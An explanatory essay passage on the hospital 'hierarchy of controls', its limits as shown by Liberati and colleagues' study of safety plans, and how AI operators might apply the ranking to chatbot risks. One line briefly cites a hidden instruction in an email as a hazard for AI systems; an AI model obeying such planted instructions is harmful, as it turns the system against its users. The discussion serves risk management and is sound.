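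Their second objection is that the hierarchy ignores how well a measure fits its hazard. If nurses miss sepsis because they have never learned its unusual signs, teaching them may help more than new equipment. The third is that it leaves out what happens after planning, such as whether managers support a measure and respected doctors accept it. Many hospital hazards arise from poor communication, which a hospital cannot prevent by building a barrier.

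All three apply to AI. The person overseeing a system may be careful or tired. A hidden instruction in an email and a user's growing attachment to a chatbot call for different measures. Busy managers may widen the permissions an engineer chose.

The study classified plans, however, and did not measure whether any of them made patients safer, so it cannot show that the 35 measures were more effective than the label "weak" implies. A review that Liberati and colleagues cite found that 78 percent of the measures hospitals adopted after investigating incidents were administrative and only 3.3 percent eliminated a hazard. That pattern could arise because hospitals chose what suited them or because they chose what was cheap and quick.

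England's health service still promotes the hierarchy. *Fall prevention through a systems approach* describes a national course, put out to tender in 2023, that encouraged patient safety specialists to use the hierarchy when judging controls. More than 650 enrolled in the course and 483 completed it.

Liberati and colleagues themselves see some value in using the hierarchy to think of options systematically. They cite work by Alan Card and colleagues, whose tool prompts people to consider each kind of control after assessing a risk. People who used it came up with more options and more varied ones. In a hospital where five out of six ideas concern procedures and training, prompting people to ask whether the hazard could be removed would correct a bias, even if the answer were often no.

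AI operators can use the ranking the same way, which suits them because they can write a policy quickly and may stop there. A firm worried about staff trusting false answers could first ask whether it needs a chatbot for that task, then whether the chatbot could quote from approved documents, then what warnings and training to add. It would probably use several of these controls, since none of them catches every false answer. Used this way, the ranking remains useful despite each of the failures above, because somebody should still try to remove a hazard first even if it adapts or moves. The firm still has to test which control prevents more harm.
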